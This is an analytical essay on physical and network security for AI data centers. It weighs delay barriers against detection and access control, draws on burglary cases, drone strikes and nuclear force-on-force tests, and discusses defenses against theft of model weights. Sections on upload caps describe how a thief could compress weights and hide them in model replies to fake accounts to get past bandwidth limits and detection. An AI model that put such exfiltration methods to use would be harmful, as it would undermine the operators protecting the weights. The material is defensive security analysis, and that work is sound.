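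The cost would depend on how much of the site has to be a Red Zone. The draft does not specify whether the machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights need their own rack, room or building. Plywood and steel mesh would be a trivial expense at a $32 billion site like Abilene, but shielding several large halls would cost far more. Restrictions on workers could also cause delays. The SCIF rules call for US companies whose workers are citizens or permanent residents, with extra precautions for anyone else, and Abilene had around 3,000 people on site at once.

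Staffing would be difficult after construction as well. Thiergart thinks that a very high share of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside the machines. The draft therefore creates its own clearance levels and allows Red Zones in remote offices, each of which would need its own walls, alarms and responders.

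The rules also protect information much better than they protect machinery. Cooling units, generators and substations hold no sensitive information, so they can stand outside the Red Zones. A saboteur who attacked this equipment might not set off a Red Zone alarm, in which case the five-minute limit would not apply. The draft lists how to isolate shared power and cooling as another open question.

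## The case for detection and access control over delay against spies

Delay ratings and the SCIF response times are both meant to get responders to a room before an intruder finishes. NPSA, the UK's protective security agency, advises data center owners to plan this way against burglars and terrorists. Against spies, it recommends a model that doesn't include delay.

### NPSA's two models

NPSA's model for forcible attack is to deter, detect and delay. Deterrence means making the site look well protected so that attackers pick another target. Detection and delay follow the principle of timely detection, but the model doesn't calculate whether the delay remaining after detection is longer than the response time.

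For surreptitious attack, such as espionage, the model combines barriers, access control and detection. The owner builds these layers as close to the asset as possible. At a training site, that might mean an alarmed cage around the racks that store checkpoints rather than a better fence. This also helps against insiders, who are already past the fence. NPSA's *Physical & Technical Measures* (2020) recommends the same two models for insider threats in general.

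NPSA's brief explanation is that the second model "focuses on detection and not delay" because spies measure success differently. It shares the detailed method only with people who have access to its advisers or its restricted website, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct. A burglar can set off the alarm and still succeed by getting away with a server, but a spy who plants a listening device has failed if the owner finds it the next morning. Ten more minutes of delay may not trouble a spy who has avoided every sensor, whereas a broken seal on the rack could ruin the operation by revealing the intrusion.

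The argument for detection and access control over delay fits a listening device better than stolen model weights, which remain just as useful after the owner notices the theft. Someone stealing weights may therefore be willing to trigger alarms. NPSA lists theft under forcible attack, where delay matters, so the room that holds the checkpoints probably needs delay as well as detection and access control.

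### What a late response can still defeat

If responders reach the room an hour after the intruder has left, the intruder's goal determines what they can still achieve.

| Aim | What the intruder needs | What responders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Steal hardware | To get away with the equipment and use or sell it | Trace the vehicle and perhaps recover the equipment |
| Copy weights | One complete copy off the site | Nothing about a finished copy |
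| Tamper with equipment | A device that stays unnoticed for weeks or months | Find and remove the device, if they know someone was there |
| Sabotage | Damage that stops the work | Repair the damage and prevent more |

Tampering is the strongest argument for NPSA's second model, because an implant operates after the intruder has left. A five-minute response time doesn't help an operator who never discovers the break-in.

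Copying is the hardest case, because a spy can succeed with one unnoticed transfer. The operator has to prevent the transfer, interrupt it or make the copy useless. If the spy takes an encrypted drive without the key, the operator can still protect or destroy the key, as long as someone notices the drive is missing.

The second model offers little protection against sabotage. NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre's *Data centre security* (2023) describes attacks that disrupt service as less likely than attacks on data, which would justify spending more on defenses against spies. But that judgment covers UK data centers in general and predates Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers by three years. The two agencies also tell customers to ask whether the operator protects generators, batteries and electrical rooms from physical attack, and whether the site has separate communications routes.

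### Encryption, sealed hardware and a second person

Supporters of the second model would rather spend money on securing the equipment than on the walls around it. Their first measure is encryption, because a stolen drive can't be read without the key. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues want decryption to happen only inside the chip, with the links between chips encrypted and the host computer unable to read the chip's memory. They found that current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the separate main processor.

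Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers a related approach, confidential computing. The hardware isolates the processor and memory that handle sensitive data and provides cryptographic proof of which software is running. A customer or the model's owner can check this proof before sending anything secret.

The chip still holds unencrypted weights, so the next measure is to seal it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes tamper-evident enclosures, which show that someone has opened them, and tamper-responsive enclosures, which disable the chip when opened. Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for decades on small devices that handle encryption keys, but AI chips give off far more heat, and sealing them makes cooling harder.

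Tamper-responsive enclosures often need a battery to detect tampering while the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests exploring a design without one. The device would derive its encryption key from physical measurements of the enclosure. If someone drilled a hole, the measurements would change and the device could no longer produce the key.

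Tamper-evident seals are simpler, but somebody has to inspect them. A one-gigawatt cluster with 10,000 racks of 72 chips has 720,000 chips. Checking a seal on each chip would take 2,000 hours of work at ten seconds per seal. One seal per rack would cut this to about 28 hours, but anyone who got inside a rack could then reach all 72 chips.

Two-person rules guard against misuse by people with valid passes. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to be present in a Red Zone and two people to approve operations on the most sensitive models. They suggest enforcing the approval rule by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it required a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. A second person can detect misuse and is hard for a spy to get around without recruiting both people.

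Access control also has to cover customers. A spy may not need to break in, because a foreign company can rent the server next door, as Feldman (2026) points out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. Exterior barriers don't delay a paying tenant. A single-tenant site avoids this problem, but some AI companies also use colocation buildings, as Meta does at Prometheus.

### A cap on outbound data

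Model weights are unusually large for secrets, and IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize several terabytes or pass them on in conversation. The operator can exploit this by limiting how much data leaves the site. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes go out, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however good the attack.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) describes in detail how machines with direct access to the weights could be kept in a separate network, with hardware limiting the rate at which data can leave it. The limit would hold even if attackers controlled every computer inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues have since included the idea in their draft. Anthropic already uses network controls of this kind and says they make theft "more time-consuming and detectable".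 It does not claim that its overall protections would stop a state that specifically targets the company.

Anthropic's phrase is accurate because a bandwidth cap delays a thief. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to leave the site at one gigabit per second, and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. The table gives these times and shows how much time a thief could save by compressing the weights first. It assumes the thief can use the entire connection.

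| Cap | One terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |

The time in the first row is too short to be much use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a measure that let someone steal the weights in ten hours would clearly be insufficient.

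*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the compression figures. Companies usually compress models by a factor of up to four, because the compressed version still has to run efficiently. A thief can compress much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to about 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair training on a billion tokens (about 0.01 percent of the original training data), its accuracy on a standard test was 1.6 percent lower. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, and that a model with 70 billion parameters might be compressed by a factor of 160. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model, but an operator who sets a cap should allow for it.

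Brown and colleagues also calculate the thief's chance of success. They assume that the thief hides the weights in a model's replies to fake customer accounts. The number of days needed, T, is the compressed size of the model divided by the amount the thief can send per day. That amount is the output per account, times the number of accounts, times the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the operator has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the chance that the theft succeeds is:

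(1 − p)ᵀ

With a cap of one megabit per second and a 5 percent daily chance of detection, a thief sending an uncompressed terabyte would have less than a 1 percent chance of success. With the same cap and detection rate, compressing the data by a factor of 16 would raise the chance to about 74 percent, and compressing it by a factor of 100 would raise it to about 95 percent.

The intruder and responder are in the same race as in a building, but responding is much easier because cutting the connection takes only minutes once someone decides that a theft is under way. Detection at almost any point in a nine-day transfer is therefore early enough to stop it, so better monitoring helps more than faster responders. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines detection and delay by checking a model's outputs for hidden data. A thief who sends too much is caught,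 and staying below the detection threshold limits how fast the data can leave.

A cap on outgoing data is awkward for a company that sends answers to customers all day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests letting the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model outside the cap. The weaker model then writes the full reply. A cap is easier to apply at a training site, since most of its data never needs to leave.

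The finished model still has to leave the building if the company serves its customers from somewhere else. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted drives, with physical safeguards, to move anything too large to send under the cap. They accept that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. Guards and locks also matter again, because the most valuable file in the building would be physically carried out.

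### RAND's design for inference sites

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) takes this approach furthest. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The design aims for SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. RAND now says operators could build such a site with proven technology.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, some of them connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A hacker can't send weights out through a link that physically can't carry data outward, whatever software the hacker controls. The most critical components have only the functions they need, and engineers check them with formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification).

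The site would be hard to work with because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND lists as operating constraints. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) report similar choices from a separate exercise on protecting an AI data center against a state. Their site has no networking, runs only intermittently and keeps as few people on site as possible. They also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

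Having few people on site makes detection easier, since anyone in the data hall is worth investigating. But a training site could not easily copy these choices. Its researchers change their code often, its chips need frequent repairs, and stopping a run for days at a time leaves very expensive equipment idle. RAND's design protects a model after training, but by then a spy may already have taken a checkpoint from the training site.

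### Undisturbed time with the hardware

Advocates of delay can reply that all these measures assume nobody gets undisturbed time with the hardware. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume a thief who is not on site and so can't copy the weights to a USB drive. Redwood Research's proposal estimated a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to get past the building's physical security instead. Even in that best case, protection depends on the building, and the proposal calls for thick concrete walls, a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves and staff who work in groups of five.

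Other work on securing AI hardware also depends on physical security. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* observes that weights must leave either physically or through the internet connection, so network defenses are enough only if physical security is perfect. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the AI safety research institute MIRI calls physical security "a prerequisite" and would not rely on seals or hardware keys as the only protection against tampering.

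Undisturbed time matters because copying on site is fast. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second could copy a one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes, and a cap on the internet connection would not slow it. If guards arrived eight minutes after the copying set off an alarm, the thief would have less than half the file. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. A few more minutes of delay or a faster response could therefore determine whether this thief gets the whole file.

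Delay also helps protect sealed hardware, because an attacker needs time to drill, cut or probe an enclosure without triggering its tamper detection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that some tampering would be difficult to carry out on a large fraction of a data center's chips without detection. This difficulty helps against an attacker who needs thousands of chips, but a spy who wants to listen in may need to tamper with only one.

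British advice also still includes delay as a defense against people who want information. CPNI, the agency that NPSA replaced in 2023, advised organizations protecting sensitive information to combine access control with physical barriers that "detect and delay".

Delay doesn't count until somebody has noticed the intruder. A technician with a valid pass, or a spy who has copied one, can spend a whole night shift beside a rack. A Class 5 container resists surreptitious entry for 20 hours, which would give a patrol or the next shift time to discover someone at work. A data hall with people going in and out all day can't offer a comparable delay.

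For spies, a more useful figure than a delay rating would be the longest time one person could spend alone with a rack before someone else noticed. Patrols, cameras that someone watches live, cage alarms and two-person rules would shorten that time. An operator could measure it by sending in a tester with a valid pass and no reason to be there.

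## What attacks on data centers show about the value of delay

People who disagree about delay ratings often have different attackers in mind. A thick wall slows someone with a saw, but it does little against a dishonest guard and nothing against a drone. Known attacks on data centers include break-ins, help from insiders and air strikes. For a few of the break-ins, public records give enough of the timeline to work out whether more delay or a faster response would have changed the outcome.

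### Burglaries in Chicago and Iceland

On October 2, 2007, masked robbers attacked the night manager of a Chicago data center run by C I Host, a web hosting company, and took at least 20 servers. ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead* reports that they held the manager, who was alone, for two hours. The robbery was at least the fourth forced intrusion there in about two years (Goodin, 2007, *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)*).

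C I Host's site would have done well on a feature checklist. The company advertised 24-hour cameras, card readers, biometric checks, keypads, an entrance with double-locking doors, and surveillance of the whole perimeter and the roof.

Accounts differ on how the robbers got in. In a letter to customers, the company said they cut through reinforced walls with a power saw. Its chief executive later said they waited in a hall for the employee to come out, then used his badge and PIN and forced him to scan his fingerprint. The company's lawyer thought the robbers probably knew the building and how the company worked, according to *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007).

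If the chief executive's version is right, a stronger wall would have made no difference, because the employee's credentials opened the door. If the letter is right, a stronger wall would have slowed the robbers somewhat, but they had time to spare. The security company's guard wasn't at his post, and nobody outside seems to have known about the robbery while it was going on. A silent alarm to the police would have helped more than any wall. Even if the police had taken 30 minutes to respond, they would have arrived about an hour and a half before the robbers finished.

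The police would then have faced violent men with a hostage. C I Host's chief executive hired an armed guard after the robbery but told ITBusiness.ca he didn't know whether a guard could have stopped it.

An earlier break-in at the same site, in September 2005, is a clearer example of wasted delay. Someone cut through a wall during the night, which may have taken seven hours. That is 21 times the longest rating in LPS 1175, the British standard for security doors and barriers. But the site had no overnight staff at the time, so the wall's resistance gave nobody a chance to respond. With a vibration sensor on the wall, police who took a full hour to arrive would still have been about six hours early. (The seven hours aren't a measurement of the wall's strength, since someone working undisturbed has no reason to rush.)

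The Icelandic burglaries were quicker. In December 2017 and January 2018, a gang broke into four data centers that housed Bitcoin-mining computers, and twice tried to break into a fifth. Modern Consensus' *New documents shine a light on Iceland’s ‘Bit Bitcoin Heist’* draws on the charge sheet and other court documents, which include some exact times.

In Borgarnes on December 15, the data center's computer system recorded the first mining machine going offline at 2:30 a.m. All 28 were disconnected five minutes later, but the police didn't hear about the theft until morning. This is the one burglary where a few minutes could have changed the outcome. Guards ten minutes away, if called when the first machine went offline, would have arrived five minutes after the last was disconnected, perhaps while the gang was still loading the van. If the gang had first needed ten minutes to break through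 a door, and a sensor had alerted the guards at the first blow, they would have arrived just as the door gave way.

On Christmas night the gang tried a window at the fifth site and gave up when an alarm went off. The documents contain no mention of guards or police arriving. The alarm alone was enough to stop them, presumably because burglars need to escape and don't know how soon someone will come. A saboteur who doesn't care about escaping might have carried on.

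The last and largest theft was on January 16, when the gang took 550 machines from a data center belonging to the IT company Advania. The burglars wore stolen guard uniforms, entered a passcode that hadn't changed since 2014 and switched off the security system. Prosecutors charged a security guard along with the rest of the gang, after phone records linked him to the ringleader. Seal (2019) reports that the only guard on the night shift had driven home ill around 10 p.m. and slept until almost seven, so no one was watching the site for nearly nine hours.

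The next table shows how each successful burglary might have gone with one of two changes. Either the barrier takes ten minutes longer to breach, or an alarm goes off when the intruders first touch the building and guards arrive ten minutes later.

| Burglary | Ten more minutes of delay | Early alarm and a ten-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2005 | No difference | Guards arrive hours before the intruder gets through the wall |
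| Chicago, 2007 | No difference | Guards arrive well before the robbers leave, but must deal with a hostage |
| Borgarnes, 2017 | No difference | Guards probably arrive while the gang is loading the van |
| Advania, 2018 | No difference | Probably no difference, because the gang had the code and switched off the system |

The middle column reflects the fact that delay helps only if someone responds before the intruders finish, and no one did in any of these burglaries. A delay rating could still have been useful. Operators would have learned little from a laboratory's rating of the door alone, but comparing delay with response time would have exposed the problem at two of the sites. In Chicago in 2005, the operators could not have expected help before morning, and Advania's site depended on one person staying awake and on the premises.

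Although the response was late, police arrested eleven people over the Icelandic thefts, according to Meyer (2018), in *Big Bitcoin Heist*, and rental records for a van helped identify the ringleader. But police never recovered the equipment, which Seal values at $2 million across all the thefts. Tracing the vehicle afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for stopping it at the gate.

Thieves at an AI site could also take more value in the same five minutes. The 550 machines stolen from Advania were worth about $500,000. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) puts the price of a single Nvidia DGX B200, a computer with eight AI chips, at roughly the same amount. Such machines are harder to carry off than Bitcoin miners, but a gang that needs only one has less to do at the target, so guards have less time to respond after an alarm.

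### Thieves who did not break in

Thieves can also steal servers without breaking in. Donelan's *Don't forget about physical security* summarizes a case at an Australian customs data center at Sydney's airport. Two people dressed as repair technicians spent two hours disconnecting equipment, then loaded it onto trolleys and pushed it past the guards. The source is only a mailing-list post and gives no motive, but the case is a fair illustration of a theft that drew no response even with guards present. Calling the repair company or requiring an escort for visiting technicians would have done more to prevent it than a stronger door.

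Thieves can also steal hardware before it reaches the data center. Fortune (2026) reports that recorded cargo thefts, covering all types of goods, fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, but the average loss per theft grew by more than a third, to almost $275,000. Verisk CargoNet, which tracks these thefts, told the magazine that AI servers and chips were an increasingly attractive target. A data center's walls don't protect hardware in transit, so an operator worried mainly about losing hardware might benefit more from securing its deliveries than from thickening its walls.

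### Attacks from outside the building

In 2021 the FBI stopped a man's plot to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, which he hoped would "kill off about 70% of the internet". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he described his plan to a confidential source in January. Agents arrested him in Texas in April, after an undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives.

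Nothing at the site contributed to this outcome. The informant gave the authorities more than two months' warning, longer than any barrier could have delayed an attack. If the man had reached Virginia with a real bomb, the distance between the fence and the equipment would probably have mattered more than the time he needed to break down a door, because a bomb can do damage from outside.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), from the US think tank American Security Project, says that protesters and anti-AI groups have already launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. It doesn't name a site or give a date for any of these attacks, so readers can't tell whether the attackers crossed a fence or whether guards could have reached them. If they threw the explosives from outside the fence, a stronger fence would not have delayed them.

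*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a November 2025 arson attack on the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data center in Meudon, France. An anarchist group claimed responsibility. A delay rating for the finished building would not have helped, because a construction site may not yet have the laboratory-tested walls and doors.

In January 2026, another anarchist network attacked power cables in Berlin and cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group cited the electricity demand of AI data centers as one reason. Such cables run for miles outside any data center's fence, so the operator can't delay an attacker there or send its own guards in time. Backup generators and a second power line are more useful against these attacks than barriers or guards. Lubrano likewise recommends more redundancy, so that no single failure can stop the system.

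The drone strikes of 2026 are the most serious attacks on the list. On March 1, Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI, and Bloomberg Government reports that it caused temporary outages. A drone strike also hit a data center in Vladimir, Russia, belonging to the technology company Yandex. DCD reported it under the headline *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

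Neither longer delay on the ground nor faster guards would have changed any of these strikes. A former US prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that there is "a minimal number of things" a data center can do against a bomb from a fighter jet. Kleyman quotes one assessment that the attack on Amazon "means missile defense on data centers", but doubts that most sites will need it.

The remaining option is to continue the work elsewhere. The American Security Project recommends standby data centers, some hundreds of miles away, but also says that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. That shortage is a particular problem for training. A checkpoint stored at a distant site would save the work done so far, but the company would still need another cluster of similar size to finish the run.

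Saboteurs may not need to go near a data center to damage it. In 2024, hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center that served Russia's military and energy companies, according to the American Security Project.

No public evidence shows that any of these saboteurs entered an operating data center. The record therefore provides very little evidence about the sabotage that delay ratings are meant for, in which someone breaks in to reach the cooling or the power supply. Such an attack could still happen, but an operator that spent its whole budget for preventing sabotage on doors would be preparing for a rarer kind of attack than those that have already happened.

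### What the surveys measure

Because so few cases are documented, reports on data center security often rely on surveys. The best known is by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals. Kleyman reports that in the 2026 edition, 61 percent of respondents ranked "human threats, internal or external" among their top concerns, compared with 58 percent for ransomware. Human threats came first for the first time in ten years.

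The American Security Project says that 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat, but the survey's category was "human threats," which is broader. It could include an employee who steals data over the network, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents had break-ins in mind. Bloomberg Government describes human threats as the respondents' "biggest" risk, but the previous year's survey asked for five top concerns rather than one, and this one may have done the same.

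Most of the increase came before the latest survey. Business Wire gives 40 percent for 2024 and 57 percent for 2025. The later increase from 57 to 61 percent could be chance if the sample was modest, and Kleyman's article doesn't give the sample size. The answers also can't reflect the attack on Amazon, because AFCOM's *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) came out on February 25, four days before the drones struck.

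AFCOM's other much-quoted figure is that 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months, up from 78 percent a year earlier. The most common changes were better surveillance, stricter vetting of vendors and contractors, and stronger perimeters and access controls. This is better evidence than a list of worries because it concerns what respondents did. However, a new camera and a rebuilt wall both count as a change, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone measured how long a new perimeter would delay an intruder or how quickly guards could reach it.

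Those who favor access control over delay could cite the American Security Project, which says industry surveys find insider breaches five times as frequent as outsider breaches. If that ratio held for physical attacks on data centers, five in six attackers would already have a pass, and stronger outer walls would help only against the rest.

But the think tank's footnote cites IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches, which covers breaches at companies in general, many of them over a network, and doesn't count people entering data centers. The ratio is therefore a poor basis for dividing a budget between walls and passes. Even a correct ratio would leave out how much harm each kind of attack does. One outside team that copied a frontier model could matter more than a hundred employees who stole spare parts.

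The individual cases are better evidence of the insider problem than the ratio. Prosecutors charged a guard in Iceland, and C I Host's lawyer suspected that the Chicago robbers knew the company's operations. The American Security Project notes that no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center.

### Model weights and unreported intrusions

None of these cases involved model weights. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, found no confirmed theft of weights by any route as of December 2025, and there is no publicly documented theft of weights through physical entry. The burglars in Chicago and Iceland wanted equipment they could sell or use, although some of C I Host's customers told Goodin they had lost sensitive data along with their servers.

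The record also contains no cases of tampering. The American Security Project warns that cooling controllers and other components from a small number of suppliers could contain hidden surveillance devices, but it does not describe anyone finding one at an AI data center.

The cases are therefore mainly evidence about hardware theft and, less directly, about sabotage from outside. For copying weights and tampering, they only suggest how someone might get in. The old passcode and stolen uniform that thieves used would work equally well for a spy, who might take nothing that the operator would miss.

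This silence does not prove that data centers are safe. The American Security Project says that intruders have gained physical access to data centers and that rival countries are the most likely and most capable culprits, but it identifies no incident. It also says that operators rarely report intrusions because they are not required to. After the violent 2007 robbery at C I Host, in which servers were taken from the racks, support staff told several customers that a router had failed, and the company took days to admit what had happened. An operator that found a broken seal but nothing missing could more easily keep quiet.

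Cases in which delay worked are also missing from public records. When a burglar sees a strong fence and drives away, nobody files a police report, and the failed attempt on Christmas night became public mostly because the gang was later caught for other thefts. Records of politically motivated attacks are incomplete too. Lubrano says there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism, and that many such attacks are listed under other headings in existing databases.

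Past burglars are a poor guide to what a state could do. The Icelandic ringleader rented a van for the last theft with his own credit card, and left the rental agreement and a sketch of the server room in a pair of jeans. The draft SL5 standard assumes a far more capable attacker. But even this gang obtained uniforms, a working code and, according to prosecutors, help from a guard. A state could do at least as much, and its agents would be more likely to leave before anybody noticed.

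## Whether delay and response could be certified at a training site

An operator can't learn from past burglaries how its own building would hold up against a trained team. To certify a delay and a response time, someone would have to measure both at that site and update the figures as the site changed. The closest precedent is in nuclear power, where US regulators have organized mock attacks on whole plants since 1991.

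### Why rated doors do not make a rated building

Testers rate a security door while it is locked. At a loading dock, the door is open whenever a truck is unloading, so it does not delay an intruder who walks in behind the truck. People inside must be able to open emergency exits quickly without a key, so an accomplice inside can immediately open an exit even if it resists power tools from outside. Roof hatches and air vents may have no rating.

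The time a site can delay an intruder changes during the day. It might be 12 minutes at three in the morning but only two on a busy afternoon, when the dock is open and staff have switched off the motion sensors. A cautious assessor would certify the two minutes. The operator could raise that figure by adding an inner dock door that stays locked until the outer one has closed.

Assessors can estimate a whole building's performance in three ways:

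| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis | Delay and detection on every path in the drawings | Paths missing from the drawings, and what guards really do |
| Component tests | How long one barrier resists given tools | Poor installation, open doors and the weaker wall next to the barrier |
| Full exercise | Whether guards stop a particular attack | Attacks that nobody staged |

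A desk analysis is cheap enough to repeat after every change to the building, but its delay times have to come from component tests. Of the three methods, only a full exercise requires guards to hear the alarm, understand it and get to the right place.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, calls its mock attacks force-on-force inspections. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these inspections worked in 2025. Each plant had one every three years, normally with two exercises. Inspectors first toured the site, learned how many guards it had and where they took up position, and played out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, the inspectors then wrote scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they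 had found.

The mock attackers had two weeks to rehearse, during which the plant could object to anything it considered unrealistic. In the exercise, the attackers and a team of guards fought each other with laser equipment and blank-firing weapons while the plant's normal guard force stayed on duty.

To win, the attackers had to simulate destroying a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain coolant from the spent fuel pool. An AI site would need its own target sets. For theft of weights, the set might be one storage system and the key that decrypts it. For sabotage it could be larger, because some training software can work around a broken machine. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique in which the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a training step. Destroying one server might delay training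 only slightly, but destroying the pumps that cool a whole hall would stop the work.

In the 33 exercises the NRC completed in 2025, the guards succeeded in 30, lost part of a target set in one and failed in two. By 1998, 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. Testing probably explains some of the improvement, but the rules and guard forces also changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

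The best argument for exercises is that, according to NRC staff, they keep revealing weaknesses that are "not readily observable through security plans", even at plants that have been through several inspections. In some exercises, inspectors saw that guards needed to move and identify targets differently to avoid shooting one another.

Exercises are much worse at estimating a probability. A plant that stopped only 22 percent of attacks would still pass two exercises in a row about one time in 20, so two passes can't support a certificate that a plant has a 90 percent chance of stopping an attack. The combined results for all plants are more informative, but an operator needs to know about its own site.

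Exercises also don't measure how long a wall withstands an attack. The attackers simulate their explosives, and few owners would let them cut through a real vault door, so the breaching times have to come from component tests. The plant also knows the date in advance. The guard who was away from his post during the 2007 robbery in Chicago would probably have been there for an announced exercise. Occasional unannounced alarm tests would be a cheap way to check whether guards are at their posts.

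### Who runs the test

The NRC has had three main safeguards against bias in the exercises it leads: a separate attack team, laser equipment that it supplies, and scenarios that it writes with little input from the plant. There are two attack teams, and neither is fully independent of the industry, because the industry's trade group manages one and two plant owners manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both.

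In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners gave plants a larger role in writing exercise scenarios (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running exercises and will instead observe one that the plant conducts. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) dates the end of NRC-led exercises to 2028.

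The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* calls the replacement "a stage-managed event". The NRC argues that the revised process makes better use of the plants' resources and that the agency still reviews and approves the scenarios. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about easy scenarios, but less so to the worry about who plays the attackers, because NRC staff acknowledge that the three safeguards don't apply when the agency only observes a plant's own exercise.

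A certificate for training sites would face a conflict of interest. In the draft SL5 standard, the company's own security officer accredits the most sensitive rooms. If that officer also chose the mock attackers, wrote the scenario and scored the result, outsiders would learn very little from a pass.

### Who would guarantee the response time

A wall delays an intruder equally long at any hour, but response time depends on people, who may not work for the site's operator.

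The operator has the most control over its own guards. It can station them two minutes from the data hall, drill them every week and fine the contractor when they are late. But in most of the United States, private guards have roughly the same powers as any other citizen. They can generally detain someone they catch breaking in and can use force to defend themselves or others. They have much less legal freedom to use deadly force just to protect property. If four burglars are carrying out a drive but threatening nobody, the guards may have to block the gate and wait for the police.

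The police have the necessary powers, but they don't promise to arrive within a set time. US courts have generally held that police owe protection to the public as a whole rather than to a particular person or business, so an operator couldn't expect compensation if they came late. Some departments won't respond to a burglar alarm until someone has confirmed a break-in, which adds minutes before officers set out. A citywide average response time for urgent calls isn't a reliable estimate for a remote site, which may be far from the nearest patrol car. Attackers can also delay the police by falsely reporting a shooting across town.

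The nuclear industry is also debating whether sites can rely on police for armed response. In January 2025 the NRC proposed letting plants count the response times of local police in their security plans, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Plants May Soon Rely on Local Cops for Security* (2025). A broader proposal in 2026 would let reactor owners dismiss their armed responders and rely entirely on off-site police, according to *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the proposal. If regulators accept police response at reactors, AI companies will probably ask for the same treatment. Relying on police would be safe only where the barriers hold until enough officers arrive to stop an armed team.

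A training site could also be built on government land. In July 2025 the US Energy Department selected four of its own sites for AI data centers, among them Oak Ridge and Savannah River, where armed guards already protect nuclear material. A training site there could have trained responders nearby, but they wouldn't automatically be obliged to come. The lease would have to specify whether the government's guards protect the private tenant, how soon they must arrive, and which alarm they answer first if two go off at once. The Energy Department also runs mock attacks, choosing from a catalog of approved scenarios for each site, and an agreement could extend these exercises to the data center.

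Part of the response to copying could be automatic. A remote operator could cut power to the storage system within seconds of a confirmed alarm, leaving the intruders with encrypted drives and no keys. This would be useless against sabotage, since the saboteur wants to stop the work. Each false alarm could also interrupt a training run.

### How many drills would prove a number

Suppose that a certificate promises responders within eight minutes, and that they arrive on time with probability q. If the drills are independent of one another, the chance that they pass n drills in a row is qⁿ. Setting qⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the lowest on-time rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably possible:

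| Drills in a row, all on time | The true on-time rate could still be as low as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22 percent |
| 12 | 78 percent |
| 29 | 90 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent |

Running 59 drills would take almost five years at one a month, or a little over a year at one a week. Weekly drills are practical for guards who work at the site, but not for a police department, which won't send officers to a data center every week to practice.

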